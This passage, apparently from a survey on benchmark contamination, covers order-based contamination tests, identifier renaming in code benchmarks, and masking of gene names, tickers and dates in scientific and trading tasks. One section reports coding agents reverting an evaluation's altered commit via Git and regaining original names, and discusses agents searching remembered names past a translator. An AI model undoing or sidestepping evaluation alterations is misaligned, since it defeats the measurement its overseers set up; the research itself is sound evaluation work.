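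Memorized data can strongly affect results on such tasks. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the values of a financial series for 20 days and asked it to predict the next day's value. For the NASDAQ stock index, its typical error was 0.07% in 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% in 2022, which came after that data. Repeating the previous day's value would have done slightly better in 2022, with an error of 1.20%. Shuffling the days would have removed the advantage for 2020, but it would also have removed the order that forecasting depends on.

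### A contamination test based on order

A model's memory of order can also be evidence that it trained on a dataset. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on this idea, using the probability, or likelihood, that a language model assigns to a text. A dataset is exchangeable if every order of its examples was equally likely when somebody compiled it. A model that has never seen the file of such a dataset should not systematically assign a higher likelihood to the published order than to other orders, but a model that trained on the file may.

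The simplest version calculates the likelihood of the published order and of *m* random orders. If *k* of the random orders score higher, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). This is roughly the probability that an uncontaminated model would rank the published order this high by chance. With 99 shuffles the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and each shuffle requires running the model on the whole dataset again.

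Oren and colleagues therefore split the dataset into blocks of neighbouring examples and shuffled within each block. For each block they calculated

*s* = log-likelihood of the published order − average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders

and then used a t-test to check whether the average *s* was above zero. Many small preferences in the same direction can add up to strong evidence.

To try it out, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets inserted. The test detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, and none of the three that appeared once. Detection became reliable at about four copies. They found little evidence of contamination in public models such as LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B.

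The test only detects a model trained on the file itself in its published order. It misses training on paraphrases or on the sources used to compile the questions. It can also raise false alarms when the published order has a pattern, such as numbered examples or duplicates placed together. Oren and colleagues suspected this in 14 of the 57 test sets that make up MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. They asked dataset creators to shuffle their data before publication and to state that they had done so. This advice is compatible with shuffling for agents, because creators can publish one fixed random order and evaluators can give each agent a different one.

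Other researchers soon adopted the test. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every open model it tried except the base version of Gemma. Sun and colleagues used it with two other detectors to choose models that had not seen their benchmarks. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) ran it on eight small models with a set of 520 harmful requests and found nothing significant, though the training data could still contain a few copies of the set.

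False alarms have been a problem in practice. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, one model strongly favoured the published order (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2, an older general model with no documented training on medical questions. Xu and colleagues attributed both results to the way the file groups questions by source slide. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because a second general model showed no such preference. On a public copy of another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five medical and newer general models favoured the published order and BLIP-2 did not, which is much better evidence of contamination.

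*Excess Separability* (2026) instead looks for contamination in a model's internal activity, by comparing benchmark items with others the model has not seen. It faces a similar difficulty, because the two groups should be indistinguishable from their text alone. Only a random split made before training guarantees this, and the models that Oren and colleagues trained are among the few public ones with such a split.

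The order test is hard to use on agent benchmarks. It needs the likelihood that a model assigns to a given text, which many companies do not provide. Its main assumption also fails for source files, because programmers do not arrange functions at random. A model might therefore assign a higher likelihood to a file's original order even if it has never seen the file.

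## Renaming identifiers in code

Identifiers are the names that programmers give to variables, functions, classes and files. Neither removing metadata nor reordering code changes them. In Django, for example, the class `QuerySet` keeps its name, and a model trained on Django's code may be able to name the file that contains the class and describe how it works without looking. Renaming removes this cue. But good names also make unfamiliar code easier to understand, so renaming can make a task harder even for an agent with no memorized knowledge of the project.

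### Consistent renaming and scrambling

This five-line Python program adds up prices and applies a tax:

```python
def total_price(items, tax):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total = total + item
    return total * (1 + tax)
```

Consistent renaming gives each name one replacement and uses it everywhere:

```python
def f1(v1, v2):
    v3 = 0
    for v4 in v1:
        v3 = v3 + v4
    return v3 * (1 + v2)
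```

Scrambling picks a random replacement for every single occurrence:

```python
def v3(v1, v4):
    v2 = 0
    for v1 in v3:
        v4 = v2 + f1
    return v4 * (1 + v3)
```

The renamed program returns the same result as the original for every input. The scrambled one stops with an error at its third line, because it tries to loop over `v3`, which is now the name of the function. Scrambling is therefore useless for any task that requires running the code. Researchers use it as a control, because a model that does equally well on scrambled code probably wasn't following the references.

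You can tell whether a script has renamed identifiers consistently or scrambled them by taking every pair of occurrences that refer to the same thing in the original and counting how many pairs still share a name afterwards. The program above has nine such pairs: six among the four uses of `total`, and one each for `items`, `item` and `tax`. All nine still share a name after consistent renaming, but only two do after scrambling, which is about the number expected by chance with five names to draw from.

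*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) used this check in an experiment on decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into source code. The compiled programs no longer contained the original names, so the decompiler, Ghidra, generated placeholders such as `param_1` and `iVar1`. Claude Sonnet 5 then had to replace the placeholders with descriptive names, and Asjad measured how similar these were to the names in the real source code. The test set had 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones, which Asjad wrote after committing to an analysis plan and kept unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them.

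Sonnet 5 received the functions in three forms: as Ghidra produced them, consistently renamed, and scrambled. Consistent renaming removes the hints about types but keeps the references, while scrambling removes both.

The check showed that 100% of the pairs had survived in the first version of the experiment, because the script that should have scrambled the code had renamed it consistently. A full draft of the paper had drawn conclusions about references from that result. Asjad then tried a mild form of scrambling that exchanged only placeholders of the same type, but 78% of the pairs still survived because most functions had too few placeholders of each type. Drawing from all the placeholders reduced survival to 28%, close to the 32% expected by chance.

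Even this full scrambling made no detectable difference to the names Sonnet 5 came up with. On the new functions, the average similarity score changed by 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.030. A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was given the same inputs, and none of the twelve comparisons across the two models showed an effect.

Asjad gives a detection limit of 0.056, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. The full data would support a limit of 0.047, but when Asjad repeated part of the experiment with the same inputs, the limit for that part rose from 0.039 to 0.056, so the paper uses the more cautious figure. Both limits are coarse for this purpose because Sonnet 5's names for the new functions scored only 0.072 above chance. The references could have contributed half of that without the experiment detecting it.

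Scrambling also leaves the operations and constants unchanged. Given a scrambled function that counts vowels, Sonnet 5 still named its variables `str`, `vowel_count`, `index` and `current_char`, presumably because the code stepped through a string and compared characters. An agent given renamed code in a benchmark may likewise work out what a function does, and perhaps which well-known function it is, without the names.

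### Renaming a whole repository

Renaming is harder in a real repository than in a single function. The names are spread over hundreds of files, and the issue mentions some of these names while the hidden tests call others. In SchrodingerRepo, Chen and colleagues avoid most of these problems by leaving the names in the real files unchanged. Their software instead translates the names in what the agent reads and types.

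Before the run, a script goes through each file's syntax tree, which is the code broken down into its grammatical parts, and collects the names of classes, functions, module-level variables and imports. It then discards Python's keywords, built-in functions and names from outside libraries, because renaming them would break the code and they are not specific to the project.

The script splits each remaining name into words and gives each word a plausible substitute. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, because `Query` maps to `Ledger` and `Set` to `Suite`. Other names that contain `Query` can then use `Ledger` as well, so an agent can still see that they belong together. The script keeps capitals, underscores and dots, so a class name still looks like a class name. File paths change too. In one Django task, these were some of the replacements:

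| Original | What the agent saw |
|---|---|
| `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` |
| `django/db/models/base.py` | `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/anchor.py` |
| `get_%s_display` | `render_%s_label` |

A random seed determines the substitute names. Chen and colleagues used three seeds for every task, so the names in the same repository differed from run to run, and a future model can't simply memorise the renamed version.

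During the run, a translator operates between the agent and the repository. When the agent opens a file, the translator replaces the original names in the output with the new ones. When the agent types a command, the translator restores the original names before the command runs. It changes only the parts of a command that can contain names, such as paths and code, and not the command word. It also records which substitutions have appeared so far and reverses only those, which reduces the risk of turning an ordinary word in the agent's code into the name of a Django class.

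The framework compares the final contents of every changed file with the original contents and submits the difference, instead of relying on the patch text that the agent prints at the end. The files keep their original names throughout, so the usual hidden tests can grade the result. Human reviewers checked 100 random tasks for each type of alteration and confirmed that the altered version posed the same problem.

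Anyone who copies this design should check whether an agent can find original names by typing them from memory. An agent that suspects the code is Django might search for `QuerySet`. Since that isn't one of the new names, the translator would leave it unchanged, and the search would run on the real files and find the class. To prevent this, the translator would have to block original names that the agent has not seen.

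### What renaming cost the agents

SchrodingerRepo has four levels of alteration. The first rewords the issue, the second renames, the third reorders definitions, and the fourth rewrites the code around the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Solved, original (%) | Solved, renaming only (%) | Solved, all four levels (%) | Extra actions, renaming only | Extra actions, all four levels |
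|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 | +63% | +62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 | +33% | +76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | +112% | +116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | 42.3 | – | +81% |

With all four levels applied, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The 14.4-point drop was Gemini's, but Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. On the full benchmark, the largest drop was 11.2 points.

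Renaming alone caused most of each model's loss. It lowered GPT 5.1's score by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 when all four levels were applied together. Renaming accounted for 6.4 of the 11.2 points GPT-5.4-mini lost and all 6.0 that DeepSeek lost. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models but lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points. The effects of the four levels overlap, so designers can't estimate the combined effect by adding them up. DeepSeek's separate losses add up to 11.6 points, almost twice what it lost with all four applied.

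The agents also worked much longer. Between 82% and 84% of the extra actions went into finding their way around the repository, and few into editing or testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read more files and ran more searches, while DeepSeek often ran small pieces of code to see what they did. With all four levels on, both models read about three and a half times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for).

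In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions to fix a bug in the original repository and 217 to arrive at the same patch in the altered one. Django automatically creates a method called `get_FOO_display()` for certain fields, and the bug was that it overwrote a user-written method of the same name. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` and found the right file at once. In the altered one, it listed folders, searched both source and test files, and built a small example to check what the renamed method did.

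That run came close to the limit of 250 actions. Agents might have solved some of the tasks they failed after renaming if they had been allowed more actions, and a benchmark with a tighter limit would probably show a larger fall.

The agent may have searched longer because it could no longer use its memory of where things are in Django, or because the new names were worse. `QuerySet` describes a set of database query results, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because renaming did not change GPT-5.4-mini's score on issues newer than the model.

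*When Names Disappear* (2025) provides more direct evidence that names can trigger recall. Models had to predict a program's output for new inputs, and sometimes gave the output that the original dataset listed for the old input. Removing the names made this much rarer and often stopped it altogether. Working through the code would not have led a model to the old answer, so the names must have helped it recall that answer.

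The effect of renaming also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested their alterations on 144 questions from SWE-QA, a benchmark where agents answer questions about a repository without changing it. Renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 66.4, but DeepSeek's only from 73.0 to 72.5. DeepSeek took 41% more actions, so it seems to have made up for the missing names by exploring the repository more.

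### Opaque or plausible names

An opaque name such as `func_9f2c` has no meaning, while a plausible one such as `LedgerSuite` looks like something a programmer might have written. Opaque names are easier to produce and can't suggest anything false. But they remove all the information the old names gave about the code, and they make it obvious that somebody has altered the repository.

Qureshi and Jiang (2025), in *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models*, compared the two on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. A model read a bug report and wrote a test, which counted as a success if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code. The researchers found the methods that the repair had changed and renamed them in the code. The opaque names were hashes, strings of letters and digits computed from the old name. For the plausible ones, GPT-3.5-turbo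 read the method and suggested a new name. These are the percentages of bugs for which the model wrote a successful test:

| Model | Original names | Opaque names | Plausible names |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 24.1 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 22.4 | 21.7 |

StarCoder did somewhat better when the new names were plausible, but GPT-4o performed almost the same whether or not they meant anything. Rewording the bug reports also had little effect on GPT-4o, which then succeeded 35.5% of the time. One possible explanation is that the models depended on having seen the original names in training.

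A simpler explanation for at least part of the fall is that a test has to call the method by its current name, which the model may not have known. The prompt consisted of example reports and tests followed by the new report, and only 64% of the reports mention one of the methods that the repair changed. The model has no way to learn the new name from a report that doesn't mention the method. Even a report that does mention it would give the new name only if it was updated along with the code, and Qureshi and Jiang describe the replacement only for the code. If the report used the old name, a model with no memory of the project would also fail. An agent can open the files and look up the new name, so these large falls probably overstate how much renaming would lower its performance.

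Plausible names can also do harm if they suggest the wrong thing. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same code with three kinds of new names: similar ones, placeholders such as `var0`, and names from an unrelated piece of code. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative and then misleading, and the models often described what the misleading names suggested instead of what the code did. The effect was smaller when a model could work out the answer from the surrounding code without the name. The larger models in the study, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

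Misleading identifiers still affect newer models to some extent. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 reconstruct readable code from an obfuscated version, and wrong but plausible names carried over into the result.

Agents can notice when identifiers have been replaced with opaque names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three models on about 176,000 methods with names that obfuscation tools had replaced. The models were best at spotting the replaced names when they could look around the files like an agent. An agent that knows the names are fake may try to guess the real ones.

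For coding agents, plausible names are probably the better choice, as long as they fit what the code does. SchrodingerRepo's word-by-word substitution doesn't guarantee this, since it can rename a database query as a ledger. A designer could have a model read each function and suggest a name, as Qureshi and Jiang did, and then make sure related names still share words. Running a second version with opaque names would show how much the choice matters.

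### Rewrites that leave most names alone

Code can change a lot while its main names stay the same. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents VDL, a small programming language for generating random variants of a repository. VDL has 14 rewrites that preserve the program's behaviour. Some are changes a developer might make, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition. Others are deliberately odd. They wrap code in conditions that are always true, or add do-nothing methods with a name taken from the issue, so that an agent searching for that name finds a decoy.

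Mahmud and colleagues tested four models in two scaffolds on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs. Each variant combined three of the 14 rewrites, which always applied to the files that the real fix changes and to a random share of the others.

After renaming, scores fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but never by more than 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The significance results also depend on an approximate method. An exact calculation has a margin of 7 to 8 points, which is larger than any of the drops. The drop also varied by scaffold for the same model, with Qwen 3.6-27B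 losing 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 5.2 in the other.

VDL's renaming step applies to very few names. It renames only local variables, and it skips any that the code assigns more than once, uses as a function argument or sets from a function call. It never renames functions, parameters, imports or loop variables. It would rename nothing in the five-line program at the start of this section. `QuerySet` and the path to its file would also stay the same, so an agent familiar with Django could still navigate the codebase.

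This may be why the drops are mostly smaller than those with SchrodingerRepo, although the models and tasks also differ. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) renamed functions, classes and local variables, removed comments and moved files in 20 security tasks. Their agent's success rate at finding the known weakness fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%.

### Checking that the program still works

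No general method can prove that two large programs behave identically, so designers rely on tests. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 rewrites at every possible place in three Python projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before. They also checked each variant with the task's own tests before giving it to an agent, as SchrodingerRepo does after reordering. They never altered the test files, so the standard for success stayed the same.

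These checks depend on the quality of the tests, and they can miss mistakes in code that no test runs. A single variant can change names in thousands of places, so even a renaming rule that very rarely fails is likely to fail somewhere.

A program that behaves the same can still be much harder to work on. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately made repositories harder by routing imports through chains of four extra files, putting near-copies of the relevant file next to it, and moving constants into separate data files. The code still ran as before, but the average share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Even an agent with no memory of the projects would have had to read more files. Passing tests is therefore not evidence that a renamed repository is as easy to understand as the original.

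### Why some agents undid the changes

In early trials of VDL, agents often noticed that something was wrong with the code and restored the original with a Git command. Mahmud and colleagues then limited how many decoys a variant could contain, but some agents still restored the original code. MiniMax M2.5 looked at the history of one project, saw that the latest commit had introduced all the strange code, and reverted that commit before making its own changes. Qwen announced several times that it had reset a repository before it did so.

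It is sensible for an agent to restore the original code. A developer who found that the last commit had filled a project with conditions that are always true would assume that somebody had damaged it. But a run on restored code no longer measures the effect of the alteration, and if the alteration included renaming, the agent can see the original names again.

Other agents kept the altered code but wasted effort on it. Claude Opus 4.5 simplified some of the odd conditions in its patch, which made the patch longer and more likely to break something. Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail near a string that VDL had split in two, blamed the failure on the split, and submitted a patch that was wrong.

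The simplest way for an agent to undo the renaming is to restore an earlier version from the repository's history. Designers can prevent this by reducing the history to a single commit that already contains the new names. Plausible names also give the agent less reason to suspect that anything needs repair.

### Where renaming breaks programs

Renaming scripts usually work from the syntax tree, which distinguishes between a variable called `total` and the text "total". But many programs use text to look up names. In Python, `getattr(report, "total_" + period)` builds a name while the program runs, then looks it up. If `period` is "month", it looks for `total_month`, which doesn't appear in that line. A script that renames `total_month` elsewhere will break this lookup without warning.

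Reflection, in which a program inspects or uses its own names, is common in the projects that benchmarks draw on. The testing tool pytest matches the names of a test's parameters with the names of the functions that supply its data. Django names database tables after classes by default. The `get_FOO_display()` bug also involves reflection, because Django builds the method's name from the text `get_%s_display`. SchrodingerRepo could show this text as `render_%s_label` because the real file never changed.

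Designers who rename identifiers in the real files have to find the names that can't be changed safely and leave them alone. Shen and colleagues exclude names that can affect lookups at run time, then compare the syntax trees to check that only names have changed. Mahmud and colleagues skip any place where they can't establish from the code that a rewrite is safe. These exclusions protect the program, but a model may still recognise the names left unchanged.

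Renaming a project's public interface, the names that other software uses, causes a similar problem. If a designer renames a library's main function, every installed package that calls it stops working. Command-line options and the keys in configuration files are public names too. These public names are often the hardest to remove, and they are also the ones a model is most likely to have memorised, since they appear in tutorials and in thousands of other projects.

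The hidden tests also call the project's code by its original names, so they break when the code is renamed. One solution is to rename the tests in the same way as the code. Shen and colleagues do something similar for short programming exercises, where the evaluation calls the function by its new name. SchrodingerRepo instead grades the patch in the original names. The issue must also use the new names. If it refers to `QuerySet` while the files contain `LedgerSuite`, the agent can't find what the issue is about, and it also learns the original name.

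Names that don't exist in the code yet are harder to handle. No mapping can include `edit_only`, the parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled from memory, because neither the old code nor the issue contains it. If a test requires such a name and renaming stops an agent from recalling it, the agent fails even if its code is otherwise correct. The renaming would then seem to have made the agent worse at fixing bugs, when it had only stopped the agent from recalling a name. Designers should look for such tests before they rename anything, and either drop them or put the required name in the task description.

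## Masking names, dates and values in scientific and financial data

A mistake in renamed code usually makes the program crash or fail a test, but a data file with a masking mistake normally opens without an error and gives a different answer. For example, if a script replaces a gene's name in the data but not in the question, the agent can't find the gene and has to guess. Designers therefore have to check that the expected answer is still correct and that the agent can still reach it. Dates and measurements can also identify the source of the data, even after every name is masked.

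### Replacing gene names with codes

Zhang and Li masked ten of their 18 BAISBench questions, all of which name genes in the question or the answer options. The tendon question normally lists PECAM1 and three other well-known genes as answer options. After masking, the agent sees four opaque names such as G21386 and has to use the data file to find which is most active in endothelial cells.

For each question, a script assigned a random code to every gene. It used the same codes in the main table and raw counts of every data file, in the question, in the options and in the background text about the study. Some cell labels contain gene names, such as "CD14+ monocytes", so the script also changed those. Zhang and Li deleted all the other columns describing the genes, including their Ensembl database identifiers, which can be used to look up the names.

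They kept a few gene names that have a second meaning. CTRL is a gene, but in these studies it also marks the control group, so a simple search-and-replace would have turned the control label into a gene code. In another question, the experimental groups are patients with mutations in TET2 or DNMT3A, so they kept those two names as well. They left out an eleventh question because it refers to its gene only as "the rod opsin gene", which nobody could find in a file of codes.

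Finally, they recalculated the statistic that decides each question on every masked file. It supported the same option as before on all ten questions. These are the percentages of correct answers, with three runs per question:

| Model | With data, real names | With data, masked | No data, real names | No data, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 90 | 97 | 37 |
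| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 83 | 73 | 3 |
| All three Claude models | 94 | 91 | 87 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 93 | 87 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 90 | 83 | 87 | 27 |

The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%, which could be due to chance.

Each change is hard to interpret without the other. The agents answered 91% of the questions correctly once they had the masked files, so the fall to 27% without data does not mean that the questions stopped making sense. If the agents with data had kept their accuracy (94% before masking, 91% after) by still recognising the genes, they would also have done well without data. The agents' answers without data therefore depended on the gene names, and the masked files contain enough evidence to answer without those names. Having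 the data raised accuracy by 7 percentage points before masking and by 64 after it.

The numbers don't show how the agents reached their answers when they had both the data and the names. Agents that analysed the files properly could also have scored 94%. Zhang and Li tested this separately with files whose evidence they had reversed.

The scores behind the 27% also differed widely between models. Haiku scored 3%, far below chance, presumably because it often gave no answer. Opus and Sonnet were still right almost 40% of the time, partly because the models recognised one study from its background text.

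These ten questions suit masking because an agent can answer them by comparing gene activity, without knowing what any gene does. Other analyses use information in the names. For example, the names of human mitochondrial genes start with "MT-", and biologists use these genes to find and discard damaged cells. An agent that sees only codes can't do this step. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) gives similar examples from chemistry, where a systematic name describes a molecule's structure and a drug name ending in "-mab" indicates an antibody. The paper advises against masking such names.

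Gene names can also influence a task that has no single correct answer. Cuccarese gave Claude a table of 100 genes for each of four cancers and asked it to rank the 20 best drug targets using only the figures in the table. On average, the lists made with and without gene names shared 84% of their genes and included the same number of targets of approved drugs. In colorectal cancer, KRAS ranked first under its name and fifth under a code. When the name was visible, the model justified its choice by citing existing KRAS drugs, information that wasn't in the table.

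The justification is better evidence of the names' influence than the 16% of choices that changed, because Cuccarese ran each condition only once per cancer, and two runs with the same prompt would probably have differed somewhat too. In a similar test with about 500 US companies, an average of 7 of the 20 recommended stocks changed when the model saw their tickers, the short codes that identify stocks. Cuccarese repeated this comparison five times but didn't report how much two named lists, or two masked lists, differed from each other.

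### Hiding tickers and dates from a trading agent

A trading agent keeps requesting new data over many days, so the masking has to continue throughout the run. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents KTD-FIN, a benchmark in which an agent trades stocks from the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The agent starts with one million yuan and sees only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, with no news or information about what the companies do.

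KTD-FIN has four levels of masking. At the "bright" level, the agent sees real tickers and dates. "Stock-blind" replaces the tickers with aliases such as `asset_0006`, "date-blind" replaces the dates with day numbers such as `day_+12`, and "blinded" replaces both. The two partial levels help separate what a model associates with a company from what it associates with a period.

Masking only the first prompt would fail as soon as the agent used a tool, because the database stores real tickers and dates. The scaffold therefore translates in both directions, much as SchrodingerRepo does for code:

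1. At the start of an episode, which is one run through a test period, it creates a list that links every ticker to an alias and every date to a day number.
2. It writes the prompt with the aliases.
3. When the agent asks for the recent prices of `asset_0006`, the scaffold looks up the real ticker and sends that to the database.
4. It replaces the tickers and dates in the result before the agent sees it.
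5. When the agent orders `asset_0006`, the scaffold trades the real stock.

An alias must stay the same during an episode so that the agent can track its holdings from day to day and match a stock across different tools' results. The aliases change between episodes, as SchrodingerRepo's substitute names do, so that a future model can't memorise them from published logs. Because the agent sees each stock's entire price history under one alias during a run, the change can't prevent it from working out identities within that run, although Zhu and colleagues say it does.

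The scaffold calculates returns, volatility and losses from the original series, so the masking can't distort them. A stock that rises from 100 to 110 yuan has a return of 10%. If a designer disguised the prices by adding 50 yuan before calculating the return, the stock would appear to rise from 150 to 160 yuan, a return of only 6.7%.

Multiplying all of a stock's prices by the same number could be a useful addition and would keep the return at 10%. One of KTD-FIN's tools returns daily prices, and Zhu and colleagues do not mention rescaling them. Very few Chinese shares cost more than 1,000 yuan, so an agent may be able to guess the company from a price that high. If each stock had a different random multiplier, the agent would see unfamiliar prices but correct returns. The scaffold would also have to convert any order that specifies a number of shares.

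The benchmark leaves each stock's board, or market segment, visible so that an agent can determine the stock's daily price limit. Prices can move by at most 10% a day on the main boards, 20% on two growth boards and 30% in Beijing. An agent needs to know the limit because the simulator rejects purchases of a stock that opens at its upper limit and sales of one that opens at its lower limit.

Day numbers can also reveal when markets are closed. In a published log from the first test period, the current day is `day_+0` and the latest data come from `day_-3`. That period started on Monday, 1 April 2024, so the numbers apparently count calendar days and reveal the weekend. A week-long market closure would also leave a visible gap, which would suggest the time of year. Counting only trading days would avoid this.

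### What trading agents did without the names

Zhu and colleagues tested the model Step-3.5-Flash with three amounts of information. In the memory-only mode it got a list of stocks and its account balance, but no prices. In the fixed-candidate mode it also got a table of figures for a selection of stocks, and in the open-research mode it could use six tools to look up what it wanted. These are its median returns:

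| Mode | Real names and dates (%) | Both masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | −2.11 | −1.83 |
| Fixed candidates | −3.61 | −3.76 |
| Memory only | −0.16 | 0.00 |

With real names visible, the model bought stocks for reasons such as "defensive blue-chip". With the names hidden, it made no trades in any of the 25 combinations of test conditions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ticker, not the data, had caused the trades.

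The paper's introduction states that the model had price figures in these 25 cells, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. The same model traded masked stocks when it had such figures and held only cash in the memory-only mode, so the 25 cells probably come from that mode. If so, they show that real names were enough to make the model trade without any data, but not that it ignored the data when it had them.

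The reasons the model gave for its trades in the other modes also changed. When it could see real tickers, it called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and recommended a stock from the rare-earth sector, although its data didn't include sectors. When only the dates were real, it still mentioned "valuation" and "fundamental support", which it had no information about, but no longer connected them to a particular business. With both masked, it cited recent returns, volatility and losses. Zhu and colleagues published only three or four examples for each level, so these may not be typical.

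Masking had little effect on the model's returns. With masking, its median return was 0.28 percentage points higher in the open-research mode and 0.15 points lower in the fixed-candidate mode. Nine of the ten test periods overlapped with the period covered by its training data, and the index rose by 24.3% in one of them. If the model had memorized individual price movements, it should have made large profits with real names and dates. It seems to have memorized what the companies were known for, which didn't help it choose profitable investments.

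Three other models did somewhat worse with masking in the open-research mode. The median return fell from −0.15% to −1.43% for GPT-5.5, from −2.97% to −4.07% for Doubao Seed 2.0, and from −0.40% to −1.44% for Claude Opus 4.7. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences.

Trading costs could explain most of the fall in Opus's return. When the names were hidden, its annual turnover rose from 21.4 to 73.5 times the value of its portfolio. Over a test period of about 43 trading days, the extra trades add up to roughly nine times the portfolio's value. At an average cost of 0.1%, they would lower its return by about 0.9 percentage points, and the actual fall was 1.04. The other two models traded only slightly more with masking, so costs explain little of their losses.

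### When masked text loses evidence

The data in KTD-FIN come in columns, so a script can find every ticker, but names are harder to find in text. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes a trading system that masks news headlines by looking up proper nouns in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, companies and things. The system replaces "Apple", "iPhone" and "Tim Cook", since any of them would identify the company, but keeps the company's sector. Jeon and Lee don't claim that this blocks every leak.

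Extensive masking can remove part of a text's meaning. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs may be a sign of collapse at a struggling retailer but of careful cost control at a profitable technology company. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that masking the company and the number makes both announcements read the same.

To measure the loss, they collected 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. GPT-4o-mini estimated from each transcript how likely S&P was to downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. All the calls were newer than the model's training data, so that data couldn't have included the downgrades.

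The model read each transcript in its original form and in two masked versions. For the first, a program replaced names, dates and numbers with placeholders, which affected 19% of the text. For the second, a language model masked the transcript, then also rewrote it if another model could still identify the company or date.

The model predicted downgrades best from the original transcripts. Downgrades were 6.1 percentage points more common when its estimate from the original transcripts was one standard deviation higher, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 points for the masked versions. When Wu and colleagues accounted for the estimate from the original text, adding the estimate from the masked text did not detectably improve the prediction.

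They then reran the first program, leaving one type of information in place each time. Keeping the numbers and dates, or the names of companies and people, recovered much more of the lost information than keeping places or anything else, but no single type recovered all of it.

They also asked the model to score ten credit risks and quote a passage for each score. About 41% of the loss arose because the model quoted a different passage or no longer found one, and the remaining 59% because it quoted the same passage but judged it differently.

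A benchmark designer may want some of this loss. A model that sees a company's name can add what it already knows about the business, as a human analyst would, and a benchmark of how well agents read a document might reasonably exclude that knowledge. Removing the numbers is harder to justify, because they are part of the document's evidence. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are old models, and newer ones may be better at working out what a masked passage means.

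They also suggest a way to find the documents that masking has changed most. Let *R* be the model's score for the original text and *A* its score for the masked text, both standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. The gap for a document is

gap = |*A*/*ρ* − *R*|

With *ρ* = 0.9, a document that scores 1.0 before masking and 0.9 after has a gap of zero. If it scored 0 after masking, the gap would be 1. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well when the gap was large.

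Designers can calculate the gap without knowing the correct answers, so they can use it to choose which documents to check by hand. For documents older than the model, though, a large gap could also mean that masking had stopped the model from using its memory.

### Hiding the field names and rescaling the numbers

Agents can also recognise a dataset from its column headings and typical values. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when these are hidden too. In its main version, the agent writes a program that estimates each horse's chance of winning in 324 Japanese races from early 2024.

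All versions hide the names and dates. A keyed hash replaces the names of horses, jockeys and trainers with codes. The same name always gets the same code, so an agent can look up a horse's earlier races without knowing which horse it is. Computing the codes requires a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone could compute the codes for a list of known horses and compare them with those in the data. Day numbers replace the dates in the race records.

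The blinded version also hides what the fields mean. It replaces field names with opaque identifiers, and it replaces categories, such as the type of track, with tokens. It rescales numbers with a random linear map, *y* = *ax* + *b*, where *a* can be negative. The agent can still see which values are far apart, but it can't tell the units or whether a high value was originally low.

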